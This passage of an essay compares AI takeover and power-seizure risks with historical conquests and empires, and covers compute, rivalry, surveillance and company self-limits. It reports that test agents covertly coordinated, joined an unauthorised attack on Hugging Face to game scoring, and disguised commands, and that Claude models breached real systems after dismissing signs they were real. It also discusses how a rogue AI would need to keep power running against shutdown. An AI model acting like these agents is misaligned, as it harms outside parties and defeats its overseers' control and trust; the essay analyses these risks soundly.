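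Allies also want something in return. Tlaxcala kept its own government partly because it could remind the Spanish Crown of its services. Rulers who relied on machines instead of allies would not owe anyone favours of this kind.

For now, AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI based these estimates partly on satellite images and the cooling equipment, so outsiders can find such places and judge their size. An AI that turned against its owners would have to keep large, visible installations running while people tried to cut off the power.

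This dependence is a weaker check on people who use AI. A Tlaxcalan warrior knew which war he was joining, but an engineer who keeps a data centre running may not know that someone is using it to plan a coup, and would then have no reason to stop work.

Dependence on people also limits what an AI could gain from disease. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. A pathogen cannot infect a computer, whereas the smallpox of 1520 killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. But an AI that spread a disease would harm itself if it killed people it still needed to run power stations and chip factories. AI is not known to have helped cause any epidemic, so this factor is speculative for now.

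### Agents that exceed their instructions

Rulers who replaced their officials with AI agents would still have to make the agents obey. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that some agents found a way to leave each other messages. Most of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they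 could not solve.

The agents organised themselves within days. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. The activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They had broken into another company's systems, but they still needed OpenAI's computers to keep running.

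The agents were only partly like the frontier officers who took Tashkent and Manchuria. Like the officers, they attacked an outside target without orders and could make their own reports less reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found places where an agent had disguised a command it ran, always on a small scale. The analogy is weaker for motives and gains. The officers wanted promotion or fame and their governments often wanted the land, whereas the agents were trying to get a test result and their attack won nothing that OpenAI was likely to want to keep.

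The agents' case also differs because there were so many of them. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out of their limits, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent. In July the agents were not independent. One set up the main message board and more than a thousand others found it within three days, whereas a Russian officer who wanted to take Tashkent could not have recruited that many colleagues so quickly.

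The models in Anthropic's cases look more like misinformed officers than disobedient ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. It still blamed the models in part, because they dismissed signs that the systems were real and recklessly continued. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

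The earliest of these break-ins happened in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, and the first three discovered came to light only after a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Governments lost control of fewer officers where there was a telegraph, but a fast connection helps only if someone reads the messages. Anthropic had a complete record of the January break-in on its own computers and apparently did not notice it for months.

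Both companies had asked their agents to break into software, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often agents would exceed their limits in ordinary office work. They do show that current methods of control can fail at more than one company at about the same time. Such failures would also worry a would-be dictator, since an agent that ignores its limits in a test might do the same during a coup. If developers fix these failures of control, AI will be less likely to seize power for itself, but a small group trying to seize power will be able to rely on it more.

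### Would automation make rule cheaper?

In the earlier worked example, governing a territory cost 90 a year, and informal control was the better choice unless that cost fell below about 76. Suppose that half of the 90 pays officials and police, and that AI can do half of their work for almost nothing. The cost then falls to about 67.5, and conquest becomes the better choice, as long as informal control does not become cheaper too.

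Surveillance used to need a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. Some evidence suggests that AI makes this kind of control more effective. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Those governments already ruled the people they were watching, with police and courts in place, so the finding is weaker evidence about a foreign conqueror or an AI starting from nothing.

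The investigation of the OpenAI agents gives a rough idea of what machine surveillance can now do. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered about 1,300 very long transcripts as well as the messages. They could do this only by leaving much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". They used around $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for experiments. At that price, watching a whole population this closely would be very expensive, but most people's messages are far shorter and simpler.

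Surveillance is also only part of governing. Military spending made up more than four fifths of what the French empire cost France, so cheaper clerks would have saved French taxpayers little. To reduce that cost much, AI would have to replace soldiers or prevent the revolts that made them necessary. It could help rulers more where their subjects already pay for a large civil administration, as Africans did in French West Africa.

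### Rivals a few months apart

Several companies are close behind the leader. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's capability index.

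China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One cause is a shortage of high-speed memory. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, and expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output has roughly 200 times the computing power of Huawei's in 2026 and will have about 100 times as much in 2028.

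Gilpin thought that enemies could soon copy a simple weapon but might be unable to copy the organisation behind it. In AI, models seem easier to copy than chip factories. The number of chips matters because it limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI speeds up research. If capability on some measure doubles every six months, a company three months ahead of another is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

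Whether close rivals restrain a leader depends on the danger. A company or government that tried to seize power with its own AI would face others with systems nearly as good, which makes a decisive advantage hard to get. That restraint would weaken if one of them pulled far ahead, or if the others sold it what it lacked. A Council on Foreign Relations article arguing for keeping American export controls estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sellers have eroded their own side's lead before, as when smuggled Portuguese cannon reached the kingdoms around Cochin.

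Rivalry may do less to restrain an AI that acts for itself. The closer comparison is India, where the Marathas and the Nizam helped the East India Company because they feared Tipu Sultan more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry towards better safety practices also draws its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence. Developers under this pressure have less time to check their systems and more reason to give those systems important work. However, developers can still switch off their models, while the Indian rulers had no such control over the Company's army.

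Governments have cooperated little on AI so far. Amodei welcomes a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. In Fearon's terms, a hotline can help with the problem of private information, because each side learns sooner what has gone wrong. It does not address the commitment problem, because neither side can be sure that the other has slowed down.

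People disagree about how much this matters. Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small" and says little about international agreements. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligence safe would probably take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably need a deal. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious. If China then refused to negotiate, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. His case that a deal is necessary is more persuasive than his account of how either country could trust it.

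### Influence without a takeover

AI could also change who holds power without any attack. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need will shrink as AI takes over the work, and that people could lose influence even if every system does what its owner wants. They cite Critch and Russell, who describe how competition could drive the change. An institution that automates its decisions can act faster. It then has a reason to deal with other automated institutions, which are just as fast, so institutions that keep people in charge lose business.

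The change that Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles Argentina's reliance on London's lenders before 1914 more than the conquest of Mexico in 1521. The lenders seldom needed warships, because Argentina's leaders wanted to borrow and accepted the terms. But those lenders were identifiable people who profited from the arrangement. In the paper's account, there may be no outsider who planned the change, and perhaps nobody a government could pay off or expel.

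*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is questionable because AI depends on chip factories and power grids, which need a working economy and a government that can keep order. In Egypt, foreign lenders weakened the government that had to repay them until the arrangement collapsed. A collapse would not necessarily return power to ordinary people, and Egypt's led to a British occupation.

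AI companies already have informal influence, on a small scale, over the people who check them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. The influence is limited, since METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. It is also exercised by people rather than AI systems. But it works much as credit did in Argentina, because a company that can withhold access doesn't need to threaten anyone.

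### Motives and self-imposed limits

The two dangers involve different motives. The OpenAI agents went to great lengths for a test score, but nothing METR found suggests that they wanted to rule anyone. In simulated crises, small changes to the prompt altered how aggressive models were, which is also evidence against a fixed desire for conquest. An AI system with a modest aim can still attack if attacking looks useful, as happened in July. The people who run AI companies have more familiar motives. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". He also fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, a motive similar to that of the European governments that took African land before a competitor could.

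In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

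Forecasters quickly estimated what these limits would achieve. Lifland's figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Limit | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
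| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The training delay has so little effect in the model because the company's other research continues. Waiting periods have more effect, but researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout. All five figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up research, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. But that figure would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the six-week delay to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

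Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race, and it would be half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. But a delay that holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days may also reduce Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. The decision is some evidence that a company will sacrifice something for safety, though the sacrifice may have been small.

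The delay also differs from the historical cases of restraint. When Britain returned Java, it gave up something that the Dutch could not have taken back by force. Anthropic has slowed its own progress towards a stronger position, but it has no decisive advantage over anyone, so it has not had to decide how to use one. The delay therefore does not show whether Anthropic, or any other company, would hold back if it were far ahead.

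Amodei wants Congress to make such limits compulsory, with evaluators inside the companies and a government that can block the training of a dangerous model. Evaluators on site could object the same day, which would address one weakness of Pitt's India Act. Wellesley could get around that act partly because his superiors were months away by sea. But so far Amodei has published only an outline of possible legislation, and Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.
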